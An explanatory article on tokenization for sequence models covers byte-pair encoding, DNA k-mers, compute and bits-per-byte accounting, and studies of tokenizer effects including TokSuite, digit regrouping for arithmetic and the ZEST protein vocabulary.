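# Tokenization as an inductive bias, and whether better tokens can replace larger models

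## What a tokenizer decides before training begins

Tokenization cuts raw data into tokens, the units that a sequence model reads and predicts. A sequence model is a neural network for ordered data, such as the characters of a text, the bases of a DNA strand, the amino acids of a protein or the dated entries in a patient's medical record. The network works only on numbers, so the tokenizer must first convert the data into numbers. The tokenizer consists of a cutting procedure and a vocabulary, the fixed list of pieces that the procedure may use, each with its own number. In the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, token 290 stands for "the" with a space in front of it and token 6602 for "token" with a space in front (Pickled ML, *Finding Optimal Tokenizers*, 2026). Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, and training does not change it.

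Pretraining, the long first phase of training on raw, unlabelled data, mostly uses one of two tasks, which *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) explains. GPT-style models take a stretch of tokens and assign every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. BERT-style models, which are common for proteins and for much of the work on DNA, predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Both kinds of model make predictions and use computation token by token, so splitting the same text differently changes the task.

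*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a tokenizer as an encoder that maps character strings to token sequences, paired with a decoder that maps token sequences back to strings. The model estimates probabilities only over token sequences, and the decoder converts these into probabilities over text. More than one token sequence can decode to the same string. For example, a vocabulary with the pieces "t", "h", "e", "th" and "he" allows three spellings of "the", although an ordinary encoder always picks the same one.

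### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most language models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage introduced in 1994 as a method for compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically used a list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and needed a workaround for any other word. This was awkward for languages like German, where writers freely coin compounds. Using pieces smaller than words mostly removes the difficulty, because a system that has pieces for *Sonne* and *System* may be able to translate *Sonnensystem* (solar system) even if that word never appeared in training.

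Byte-pair encoding starts by writing every word of a corpus as a string of single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, replaces the most frequent pair everywhere with one new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a page of Hugging Face's online course, illustrates this with a toy corpus of five words: "hug" (10 times), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The starting vocabulary has seven letters, and the corpus is 113 letters long.

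The pair u-g occurs 20 times, with 10 in "hug", 5 in "pug" and 5 in "hugs". The next most frequent pairs are p-u at 17, u-n at 16 and h-u at 15, so "ug" becomes the first new token. After this merge, "pug" no longer contains a separate u, so p-u occurs only in "pun" and its count drops to 12. The pair u-n still occurs 16 times, so "un" becomes the second new token.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Length of the corpus in tokens |
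|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 113 |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | 93 |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | 77 |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | 62 |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun | 50 |

Hugging Face's example stops after the third merge and leaves the fourth as an exercise. The remaining pairs are p-un (12), p-ug (5), hug-s (5) and b-un (4), so the fourth merge joins p and un. Together, the four merges more than halve the number of tokens in the corpus.

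To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Bug" becomes b + ug, and "unhug" becomes un + hug. In "mug", the tokenizer replaces the m with an "unknown" marker because that letter never occurred in the corpus. Tokenizers for real models avoid this by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte (the eight-bit unit in which computers store text), so they can represent any input.

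Sennrich and colleagues point out that the number of merges is the only setting. It determines the size of the vocabulary, which is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. Meta's language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. The procedure chooses merges by frequency, not by meaning or grammar. In the toy vocabulary, "ug" is an entry because the pair is common, and the "s" of "hugs" stays separate because the pair it would form is rare, not because it marks a plural or a verb form.

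### Bytes, fixed blocks and units chosen by experts

The simplest alternative is to skip the merging and feed the model single bytes. The vocabulary then has 256 entries and needs no corpus to build. The same rule applies to all languages, but an English letter takes one byte while a Chinese character usually takes three.

DNA has an alphabet of four letters, and the traditional unit for tokenizing it is the k-mer, which *DNAMotifTokenizer* (2025) defines as a substring of length k from a DNA or RNA sequence. There are 4^k possible k-mers, which gives 64 of length three, 4,096 of length six and over a million of length ten. Developers can split a sequence into k-mers in two ways. Non-overlapping blocks of three split the twelve letters of ATGGCATTCGAT into four tokens (ATG, GCA, TTC, GAT). A window of three that slides along one letter at a time gives ten tokens, starting with ATG, TGG, GGC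 and GCA.

The sliding window barely shortens the sequence. In *HGDNA* (2026), a model that reads overlapping 6-mers, each token shares five letters with the one before, so only four tokens can come next, yet the model still scores its full vocabulary of 5,130 during training. In models that fill in hidden tokens, the neighbouring tokens reveal the answer, according to *The DNA dialect*, a guide to such models. Non-overlapping blocks do shorten the sequence by a factor of k, but the resulting tokens depend on where the first block starts. Deleting the first letter of the example changes the blocks to TGG, CAT, TCG and AT. None of the old tokens remains, although eleven of the twelve letters are the same. The blocks may also not line up with codons, the letter triplets that each specify an amino acid.

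Nobody has settled how to tokenize DNA. *The impact of tokenizer selection in genomic language models* (Lindsey, Pershing et al., 2025) compares DNABERT, which reads overlapping k-mers; the Nucleotide Transformer, which reads separate blocks; DNABERT-2, which uses BPE and shortens DNA four- to fivefold; and HyenaDNA, which reads single letters.

The remaining option, called structured tokenization, is to choose the units using knowledge of the domain. A linguist might cut words into stems and endings, and a designer who cares about arithmetic might cut numbers into groups of three digits. Medical records already contain diagnosis and drug codes that can serve as units. The most ambitious recent example is the protein model in *LEMON-ZEST* (Banerjee, Alvarez-Carreño and Petrov, September 2026), whose vocabulary comes from stretches that evolution has conserved across related proteins.

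### What the cut costs on 1,000 bytes of text

These schemes differ most visibly in their compression rate, the average number of bytes per token. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni et al., 2026) reports a rate of about 4.57 for the Llama 3 tokenizer on English web text, and 1.01 for single characters. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) reports 4.75 for the same tokenizer on a different English corpus, so the rate depends on both the tokenizer and the text.

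The compression rate goes straight into the bill for training. A standard approximation, which Limisiewicz and colleagues also use, is

C ≈ 6 × N × B / T

where C is computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), N the number of parameters in the main network, B the number of bytes of text and T the compression rate. B / T is just the number of tokens. The 6 comes from a multiplication and an addition for each parameter on the way forward through the network, plus about twice that on the way back, when training works out the corrections.

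Vocabulary size sets the number of rows in two tables, each with one row of numbers per token. The model starts by looking up the current token's row in the input table. At the end, it compares its internal state with every row of the output table to score each possible prediction. A look-up takes almost no computation however long the table is, but scoring takes more with every row. The rows are also large. In the 1.7-billion-parameter design that Gigant and colleagues work with, the input table for a vocabulary of 35,000 has about 70 million parameters, or 2,000 per row.

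Suppose two versions of a model read the same 1,000-byte text, each with a main network of one billion parameters and rows of 2,000 numbers. One reads single bytes, and the other uses a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens that average 4.5 bytes each.

| | 1 byte per token | 4.5 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 1,000 | 222 |
| Training computation, main network | 6.0 trillion FLOPs | 1.3 trillion FLOPs |
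| Parameters in each table | 0.5 million | 256 million |
| Training computation, output table | 0.003 trillion FLOPs | 0.34 trillion FLOPs |

The main network does 4.5 times less work on the shorter sequence. Including the output table reduces the overall saving to about 3.6 times. The formula leaves out a further saving in attention, the operation through which a transformer (the standard network design) relates tokens to one another. Attention compares pairs of positions, and there are about 500,000 pairs among 1,000 tokens but only 25,000 among 222. This saving is minor for short texts, but for genomes, with millions or billions of letters, Farooq and colleagues call the quadratic growth in computation prohibitive.

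Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to a model's speed. Parameters in the main network, usually called dense parameters, are used at every step. A row of the input embedding table is used only when its token occurs, so a model can gain hundreds of millions of parameters there and run hardly any slower.

A larger vocabulary makes each token's embedding row more specific but gives it fewer training examples. A billion bytes of text gives each of 256 byte values almost four million occurrences on average. At 4.57 bytes per token, the same text gives each of 128,000 tokens about 1,700 on average, and rare tokens get far fewer because common words take most of the occurrences. Some tokens may get no training at all. In the protein vocabulary of Banerjee and colleagues, about 139 tokens had still not appeared after five million sequences when the tokenizer always took the longest match.

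Vocabulary size trades off against the number of tokens in a text, as Sennrich and colleagues described in 2015. A smaller vocabulary saves space and time in the tables, but it splits text into more tokens, which take the network longer to process. Pickled ML notes that a slightly larger vocabulary makes up for an inefficient tokenizer, at least in token count.

### Inductive bias, and three things that "scale" can mean

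The case for well-chosen tokens assumes that two vocabularies with the same size and compression rate are not interchangeable. The difference between them is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit its training data equally well.

If a tokenizer splits "unhug" into un + hug, the model receives the same token as in "hug", so what it has learned about hugging carries over. If the tokenizer splits the word into unh + ug, also two tokens, the model has to learn the connection from examples. A model trained with either tokenizer could fit the training text perfectly, but the two would probably differ on new words or in how much text they needed to reach that fit. Researchers have often supposed that ordinary subword tokens supply a helpful bias of this kind. Gastaldi and colleagues described this as an open question in 2025, and Gigant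 and colleagues have since tried to separate the effect from plain compression.

A good bias might replace scale, which can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation. These often change together, so people use one word for all three, but a tokenizer can change them by different amounts, and the table above separates them.

The amount of training data is easy to misjudge when comparing tokenizers, because it depends on the unit. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models whose tokenizers differ in one setting and whose training runs have the same length in tokens. The paper warns that paired models may have trained on different numbers of bytes, since one tokenizer may pack more text into each token. "The same amount of data" is ambiguous unless the unit is given, and bytes are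 the safer choice because a text's byte count does not depend on the tokenizer.

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict how a model's loss (its prediction error) falls as parameters, data and computation increase. Their best-known practical lesson is that parameters and data should grow together, because a large network trained on little text doesn't use its full capacity, and a small one soon stops improving with more text. The Chinchilla rule of thumb, from 2022, is roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Substituting this into the formula for computation gives C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so four times the computation should allow twice the parameters and twice the data. With 10^20 FLOPs, that is about 0.9 billion parameters and 18 billion tokens.

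A rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives a byte-level model 20 bytes of text per parameter and a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer about 91, over four times as much. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models at different compression rates, largely to find out which unit the rule should use, and they favored bytes.

### Loss per token and bits per byte

Comparing models across tokenizers needs a score, and the obvious one misleads. When a model gives probability p to the token that really comes next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 10 bits for p = 1/1,024, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Let L be the sum over all tokens of a text. Then

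loss per token = L / (number of tokens)

bits per byte = L / (number of bytes) = (tokens per byte) × (loss per token)

Training software usually reports loss using natural logarithms, so *Byte Language Models* (2026) divides the loss by ln 2, about 0.693, to convert it to bits.

Suppose that on the same 1,000-byte text, the byte-level model has a loss of 1.0 bit per token and the other model has a loss of 4.0 bits per token (2.77 in a training log, which would normally use nats). The byte-level model's loss per token is four times lower, but it predicts 1,000 tokens, for a total of 1,000 bits, while the other model predicts only 222 tokens, for a total of 888 bits. The second model has therefore predicted the text better, at 0.89 bits per byte against 1.0.

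Loss per token favours small vocabularies even before training. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 256 bytes has a loss of 8 bits per token, and one that spreads it over 128,000 tokens has a loss of about 17. Most work on tokenizers therefore reports bits per byte, which corrects for the number of tokens, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that untrained models with different vocabularies still score differently on it. Neither score applies neatly to models that fill in hidden tokens, because filling blanks does not produce a probability for the whole sequence. Protein researchers therefore rely on tasks to evaluate these models, such as finding a given protein's distant relatives.

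### What did the better tokens replace?

A claim that better tokens have replaced a larger model could mean that they stood in for dense parameters, training text or FLOPs, or only that parameters moved from the network into a vocabulary table. The two models in the table have the same main network and process the same text, but the one with the larger vocabulary needs less than a third of the computation and has 256 million more parameters in each of its vocabulary tables. Whether its tokens have replaced scale therefore depends on which measure of scale is used.

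Researchers hold three competing views of tokenization. Banerjee and colleagues argue that a vocabulary with built-in domain knowledge "can substitute for massive parameter scaling" because the model no longer has to learn that knowledge. Others see a tokenizer mainly as a way to save computation, which developers can then use for more text or a larger network. On this view, it matters much less which tokens shorten the text. Still others would drop the fixed vocabulary and let the model group bytes into longer units internally (latent tokenization). The Byte Latent Transformer, for example, starts a new unit wherever the next byte is hard to predict.

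## Why the choice of tokenizer is not neutral

The three views differ on how much a good tokenizer helps, but all rest on the assumption that the choice matters. There is a simple argument that it shouldn't. An ordinary tokenizer loses no information, because decoding the tokens gives back the original text exactly. A model with enough capacity and data could therefore learn the same distribution over text from any vocabulary.

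### When nothing is lost

Gastaldi and colleagues worked out exactly when this argument holds. Call the true distribution over texts p*. A model trained on more and more tokens approaches the encoded version of p*. (Statisticians call an estimate consistent if it approaches the truth in this way as data grows.) Gastaldi and colleagues proved that the decoded estimate approaches p* if and only if

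decode(encode(p*)) = p*

A tokenizer could meet this condition for one particular distribution by luck, for example by swapping two equally likely texts. To meet it for every distribution, the tokenizer must return every text unchanged after encoding and decoding. Such a tokenizer is called exact. Byte-pair encoding with all 256 bytes in its vocabulary is exact, as long as nothing alters the text before it is tokenized.

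In practice, tokenizers often discard information. Many convert text to lower case, strip accents or standardise spaces before splitting it. Suppose that 30% of the occurrences of a word in a corpus are "Polish" and 70% are "polish". After lowercasing, the model's estimate for "polish" approaches 100%, and more data will not correct it. An "unknown" token also discards information, because it replaces many different characters.

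Even with an exact tokenizer, a trained model gives a small amount of probability to token sequences that the encoder would never produce, such as t + he for "the", because a neural network never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Strictly, the probability of a text is the sum over all its possible token spellings. That sum can take a lot of computation, and people usually count only the standard spelling.

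With those exceptions, the argument for neutrality is correct for an ideal model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) proved in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that if training always returned a perfect model, adding or removing a vocabulary entry would not change the probability of any string. Real models are finite networks trained on finite data, so the useful question is how far they fall short of this ideal.

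### One prediction or several

The tokenizer determines which strings the model predicts in one step and which it builds from several tokens. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model gives it a single probability. If it is split into "he" and "llo", its probability is the probability of "he" times the probability of "llo" after "he". The product could equal the single probability, but the network learns the two factors separately and makes an error in each.

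A string split into two tokens is at a disadvantage to a string encoded as one, and the disadvantage is largest before training. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/32,000, so a two-token string gets about 1/32,000 squared. Training then has to close a gap of about 10.4 nats in log-probability (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability).

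Lesci and colleagues estimated how much having its own token changes the log-probability a model gives a string. They used regression discontinuity, a method borrowed from economics, because directly comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary would be misleading when the tokenizer picks the frequent ones, and training a new model for every missing token would cost too much. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens in order, and the developer stops it at a round number such as 32,000. If the procedure continues past that point, the string added at place 31,990 should closely resemble the one at place 32,010, except that only the first is in the vocabulary. The researchers took 5,000 strings around the cutoff, averaged the log-probability the model gave each string across the contexts where it occurs, and fitted a trend with a jump at the cutoff. The size of the jump is the estimated effect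 of a string having its own token.

In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside it had −10.60. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 40,000, a difference of about 17 times. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was around 1 nat, or 2.7 times.

Larger models have a smaller gap, but it was about the same at 340 million parameters as at 850 million. Longer training didn't remove it either. In the 57-million-parameter model, the gap fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps and then slowly grew again, even as the model's predictions improved. All of these models are small, so the results don't show what happens at tens of billions of parameters. Nearly all the experiments also used English text.

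The estimate also applies to strings near the cutoff. With a vocabulary of 8,000 the effect was weaker, perhaps because the strings that just missed the cutoff were common enough for the model to see their pieces often in training. Because a vocabulary has a limited number of places, each string that gains a token keeps another one out. The case for structured tokenization depends on which strings should get those places, and the study shows only that a place is valuable.

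### What a short training run can learn

The mechanism is easier to see in artificial data. A Markov source is a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols, called the order of the source. Researchers use Markov sources because they can calculate the best possible loss exactly.

*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran, 2024) trained transformers on sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol has a 0.8 probability of being the opposite of the one two places back. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0.500 nats per character, while one that ignores the context and gives both symbols equal probability has a loss of 0.693. Transformers that read single characters stayed at this second level throughout the training budget, whatever their depth, width or number of attention heads. Transformers with up to 70 times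 fewer parameters came close to the optimal loss when the data was tokenized with byte-pair encoding, using a vocabulary of just ten tokens.

Oddly, the successful models still mostly ignored the context. They predicted nearly the same distribution over the next token at every position, and the improvement came from the tokens, each of which already contained a piece of the pattern. A toy tokenizer makes this easy to calculate. Take the simplest version of the source, where each symbol depends only on the one just before it, and let the vocabulary be all blocks of r characters. Suppose that the model knows how common each block is and nothing else. It then captures every dependency inside a block and misses only the link to the previous block, so its loss per character is

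(0.693 + (r − 1) × 0.500) / r

| Characters per token (r) | Vocabulary size | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.597 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.520 |

Listing every possible block is wasteful because many blocks hardly ever occur. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that vocabularies learned from data can get near the optimum with far fewer entries. They also found that one can construct a plausible-looking training text from which byte-pair encoding learns a bad vocabulary, one that falls back on single characters for much of any new text, and that the data needed to learn token frequencies grows roughly in proportion to vocabulary size.

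This is a very direct case of tokens replacing parameters, but the 70-fold figure needs qualifying. The character-level transformers also learned the source when the researchers trained them for much longer, though they took longer still as the order of the source grew. The tokens therefore mainly reduced the amount of training needed, and the data was far simpler than language.

### What a short window can hold

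Some of the disadvantage of small units would remain however long a model trained. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) considers the best possible predictor for a context window of a given length. In its example, the source has four symbols, and a lossless code writes each as two bits (a = 00, b = 01, c = 10, d = 11). A predictor that looks at the last three bits always sees at least one complete symbol, which ought to be enough if each symbol depends only on the previous one.

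But suppose the three bits are 101. The last two might be a complete b, in which case the next bit begins a new symbol. Or the first two might be a complete c and the final 1 might be the first half of a c or a d, in which case the next bit finishes that symbol. The predictor has to make the same prediction in both cases. Suppose the cases are equally common, and the next bit is a 1 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second. A predictor given the symbol boundaries could achieve an average loss of about 0.47 bits. Without them, the best prediction is fifty-fifty, which gives a loss of one bit.

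Fesharaki and colleagues proved that this kind of splitting never lowers the best achievable loss and can raise it, even when the window grows in proportion to the longer sequence. Merging symbols has the opposite effect. On a two-symbol source of order 12, a transformer reading single symbols needed a window of 12 to reach the optimum, while one with a window of four tokens approached it as its vocabulary grew. Average token length is an imperfect measure of this benefit, because a window containing only short tokens may not reach back far enough.

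The authors suggest that this result may be one reason byte-level language models have lagged behind. It probably explains only a little of the gap in today's models, because their windows cover thousands of bytes. In the standard text encoding, a byte's value also shows whether it begins a character, and spaces show where most English words begin. The longer sequence is still a disadvantage, and Gigant and colleagues have run experiments on real text that separate this disadvantage from the effect of the boundaries themselves.

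### Fourteen tokenizers and one model

Two language models from different companies differ in so many ways that a difference in their behaviour can't be traced to the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 14 models, each with a different existing tokenizer and about a billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. The models had the same architecture and saw the documents in the same order, for the same number of training tokens. Their starting values also matched, so a token that occurs in several vocabularies began with the same vector in each.

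They then wrote easy questions, such as the capital of France, which most of the models could answer. Native speakers translated them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish and altered them as real users do, with typing errors, missing accents, text typed on the wrong keyboard or decorative characters. The score is the share of its accuracy that a model loses on the altered questions, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.25. The table shows five of the 14.

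| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Text read in training | Accuracy on clean questions | Average loss of accuracy | Loss with decorative characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 100 GB | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 GB | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 452 GB | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 GB | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 GB | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

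TokenMonster lost the least accuracy, although its vocabulary is small and comes only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that its consistency helps, since it uses one unit for "hello" with or without a space in front, where many tokenizers use two. TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions. XGLM scores unusually well on decorative characters because its tokenizer converts them to plain ones before splitting the text. This conversion is the kind of loss that Gastaldi and colleagues warn about, and it means that a model with this tokenizer can never write such characters.

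Chance in training, rather than the tokenizer, could account for many of the remaining differences. Most of the 14 average losses lie between 0.22 and 0.27, and when the researchers trained the Llama version from three different random starting points, they got 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. They also checked whether the differences arose because some models had read more text. They retrained four models on identical text, and the average losses were between 0.23 and 0.25. TokenMonster's lead looks real, as do some of the large gaps on particular kinds of alteration.

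Altıntaş and colleagues go further and call tokenizer design "the dominant factor" in this kind of robustness, ahead of model size and training. When they trained the Llama version at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the average loss was 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, a small improvement for a model more than 20 times as large. But on English text with noise such as typing errors, the loss fell from 0.20 to 0.09.

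Their tests of released models also fit the claim poorly. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters lost 0.11, while their own billion-parameter model with the same tokenizer lost 0.26. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters lost 0.13, while their billion-parameter model with its tokenizer lost 0.26. The released models had different data and far more training, so the comparison is loose, but the improvement is larger than the range between the 14 tokenizers. The experiment shows that the tokenizer matters when all else is equal, but not that it matters more than scale.

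### Do models simply adapt?

Defenders of neutrality can still argue that how text is split hardly matters once a capable model has learned how its tokens are spelled. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on finished models, with no further training. It split the text of 20 benchmarks in ways the models' own tokenizers never would, using only tokens already in the vocabulary. For example, "cat" might be split into "c" and "at", or into three letters.

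The models kept a surprisingly large share of their usual performance. With randomly chosen cuts, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) kept 93.4% on average, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) kept 87.7%, and OLMo 2 (7 billion) kept 73.1%. With single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models that were better to begin with also kept more of their performance, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

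The way text is split into tokens can still affect a model's results, however. Zheng and colleagues found four tasks where a different split improved results. For three of the tasks, they gave Llama 3.1 single characters, and for arithmetic they only regrouped the digits.

| Task | Usual tokens | Different cut | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% | 7.0 |
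| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% | 7.7 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% | 14.3 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% | 33.7 |

The arithmetic result arises because the tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. People group digits from the right, as in 1,000,000, but the Llama 3.1 tokenizer splits the same number into 100, 000 and 0. One of the sums in the test was 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395.

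| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups from the left | 849 207 991 3 | 487 727 848 2 | 133 693 583 95 |
| Groups from the right | 8 492 079 913 | 4 877 278 482 | 13 369 358 395 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, 8,492,079,913 + 4,877,278,482 works like column addition with three digits per column. The last groups, 913 and 482, add to 1,395, which gives 395 and a carry of 1. Then 079 + 278 + 1 is 358. Next, 492 + 877 is 1,369, which gives 369 and a carry of 1, and 8 + 4 + 1 is 13. Each group of the answer depends on the two matching groups in the inputs and at most a carry. The last token always counts units and the one before it always counts thousands.

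When digits are grouped from the left, the first column is 849 + 487 = 1,336, and the second is 207 + 727 plus a carry of 1, or 935. But the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so its group boundaries fall in different places. Its second token, 693, consists of the 6 from the end of 1,336 and the 93 from the start of 935. A token's place value also depends on the length of the number. The 991 here counts tens because one digit follows it, but in a number one digit shorter it would count units. A model can learn to keep track of this, but doing so uses capacity and training examples on a problem that the tokenizer created.

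Regrouping the digits nearly doubled Llama 3.1's score without changing any parameters, so the model evidently already had most of the skill it needed. This supports both sides to some extent, because the model could use groups that its tokenizer would never have produced, but the usual groups had been holding it back. No one way of splitting text was best for everything. Single characters helped Llama 3.1 with spelling and code but lowered its performance across the 20 general benchmarks by about a fifth.

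The ability to adapt also depends on the kind of training. All the models in these tests had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good answers. Versions that had only been pretrained produced misspelled, repetitive text when given single characters, though they still recovered the meaning. When asked to repeat a word split into unusual pieces, the pretrained Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. But when asked to tell a real misspelling from a correctly spelled word in unusual pieces, they picked the misspelling only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, which is close to chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat the unusual pieces as spelling mistakes. The pretrained model continues text in the same style, so it makes more mistakes, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently even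 when the request seems badly written.

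## The view that informed tokens can replace parameters

Regrouping digits helped Llama 3.1 with a single skill. The boldest view of tokenization extends that result to whole fields of knowledge, claiming that a small model with an informed vocabulary could perform as well as a large one.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that informed tokens can replace parameters in protein models. Their model, LEMON, reads proteins using ZEST, a vocabulary of conserved segments. LEMON has about 200 million parameters and trained for a week on one GPU. It scores higher at finding distantly related proteins than models with 600 million to 3 billion parameters.

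### Proteins, folds and distant relatives

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Large proteins often consist of several domains, which are stretches of the chain that fold more or less independently. A domain's fold is the overall arrangement of its parts, mainly spirals and flat sheets.

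Residues change over evolutionary time, but changes that destroy a useful shape tend to die out, so two proteins can keep the same shape long after their sequences have stopped looking alike. According to *In the twilight zone of protein sequence homology* (Kabir, Moldwin and colleagues, 2024), structure and function are usually well preserved when more than about 30% of the aligned residues match. Below this level of identity is the "twilight zone", where comparing sequences no longer reveals which proteins are related. Related pairs in this zone are called remote homologs.

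Researchers can test whether a model finds remote homologs by checking its results against SCOP or CATH, two databases that sort protein domains of known structure into nested groups. In SCOP, a family contains close relatives, a superfamily contains families that probably share an ancestor, and a fold contains superfamilies with similar structures. At the fold level, a protein's remote homologs are those in the same fold but a different superfamily.

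Kabir and colleagues ran the test as a search. A model turns each protein into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the search ranks all other proteins by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. In the hardest version, no two proteins in the database share more than 10% of their residues, and an average query has about 68 true matches at the fold level and about 6,700 non-matches. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen match ranks above a randomly chosen non-match, so guessing gives 0.5. Seven protein language models trained only on sequences lost 7.6% of their AUROC on average between the easiest and hardest versions. Kabir and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned enough about structure.

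### From alignments to a vocabulary

Biologists find the constant stretches of a protein family by writing related sequences one above another, so that corresponding residues share a column. In this invented example, the bottom row shows the letter where the sequences agree and an x where they differ.

| | Aligned residues |
|---|---|
| Protein 1 | M A G K S T L Q R L V D P |
| Protein 2 | T E G K S T W A H L V D K |
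| Protein 3 | S N G K S T V E M L V D G |
| Consensus | x x G K S T x x x L V D x |

The consensus contains two unbroken runs, GKST and LVD, and ZEST starts from runs like these. Banerjee and colleagues took the consensus sequences of 765,248 profiles, each a statistical summary of one alignment. They extracted every run of three or more residues, then dropped those that occurred only once or repeated a single letter.

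Next they clustered the runs at 70% identity, and every run in a cluster received the same token. By that rule a run of four residues can share a token with one that differs in a single position, since three matches out of four is 75%. A run of three cannot, because two out of three is only 67%. They then scored each cluster by

score = (number of occurrences) × (length)^1.5

and kept the top 31,975. The exponent favours long runs, which are rarer. A run of twelve residues ranks level with a run of three that occurs eight times as often. Adding the 20 single residues and five special markers brings the vocabulary to exactly 32,000.

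The tokenizer works from left to right, taking the longest entry that fits and using a single residue when no longer entry does. If the two runs from the example were the only longer entries in the vocabulary, Protein 1 would become M, A, GKST, L, Q, R, LVD and P, eight tokens for thirteen residues. The real vocabulary averages 3.3 residues per token, so a window of 1,024 tokens holds about 3,380 residues.

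Longer vocabulary entries can keep shorter ones from ever being used, so Banerjee and colleagues had the tokenizer choose a random shorter match about 15% of the time during training, for example GKS followed by T instead of GKST. The same protein is then split slightly differently on each pass, and the model gets some training on the short entries.

A model that reads single residues has to learn from many examples that two variants of a conserved run play the same role. ZEST gives both variants the same embedding, so the model treats them alike from its first training step. *evoBPE* (2025), whose method is now called PUMA, pursues the same goal differently. It starts from byte-pair encoding and uses published tables of how readily one amino acid replaces another to propose mutated versions of each candidate pair. Banerjee and colleagues object that such tables record general tendencies,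 whereas alignments record what evolution conserved.

Most tokens in ZEST, however, are not shared. Of its 31,975 multi-residue entries, 27,524 (86.1%) each stand for only one run of residues, and the remaining 4,451 together cover 43,388 different runs. For most of the vocabulary, then, the evolutionary knowledge consists only of which strings are included and where sequences are split.

Short entries can't hold much of that knowledge either. The median entry is four residues long. There are only 8,000 possible strings of three residues, so a vocabulary of 32,000 has room for all of them, and a three-residue entry may be more a common triplet than a signature of a protein family. The longest entries, of up to 82 residues, could hold more, but an average of 3.3 residues per token suggests that the tokenizer seldom uses them.

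### What a shared token loses

A tokenizer that gives two strings the same token is no longer exact. If GKST and GKSS share an entry, the model's input does not specify which of them the protein contained, and changing one residue can disable an enzyme.

Banerjee and colleagues deal with this by training the network on two tasks at once. One output head predicts the hidden token from the full vocabulary, as usual. The second copies the network's output for each token to every residue it covers, adds the residue's position in the chain and within the token, and predicts which of the 20 amino acids belongs there. This penalises the network whenever its internal state carries too little information to recover the protein's amino acid sequence.

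Without the second head, the embeddings of different proteins pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical directions. Adding the head lowered the average to 0.12. After further training for search, the version with both heads reached a fold-level AUROC of 0.875, against 0.825 for the version with only the token head. Mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when true matches are at the very top of the list, rose from 0.192 to 0.316.

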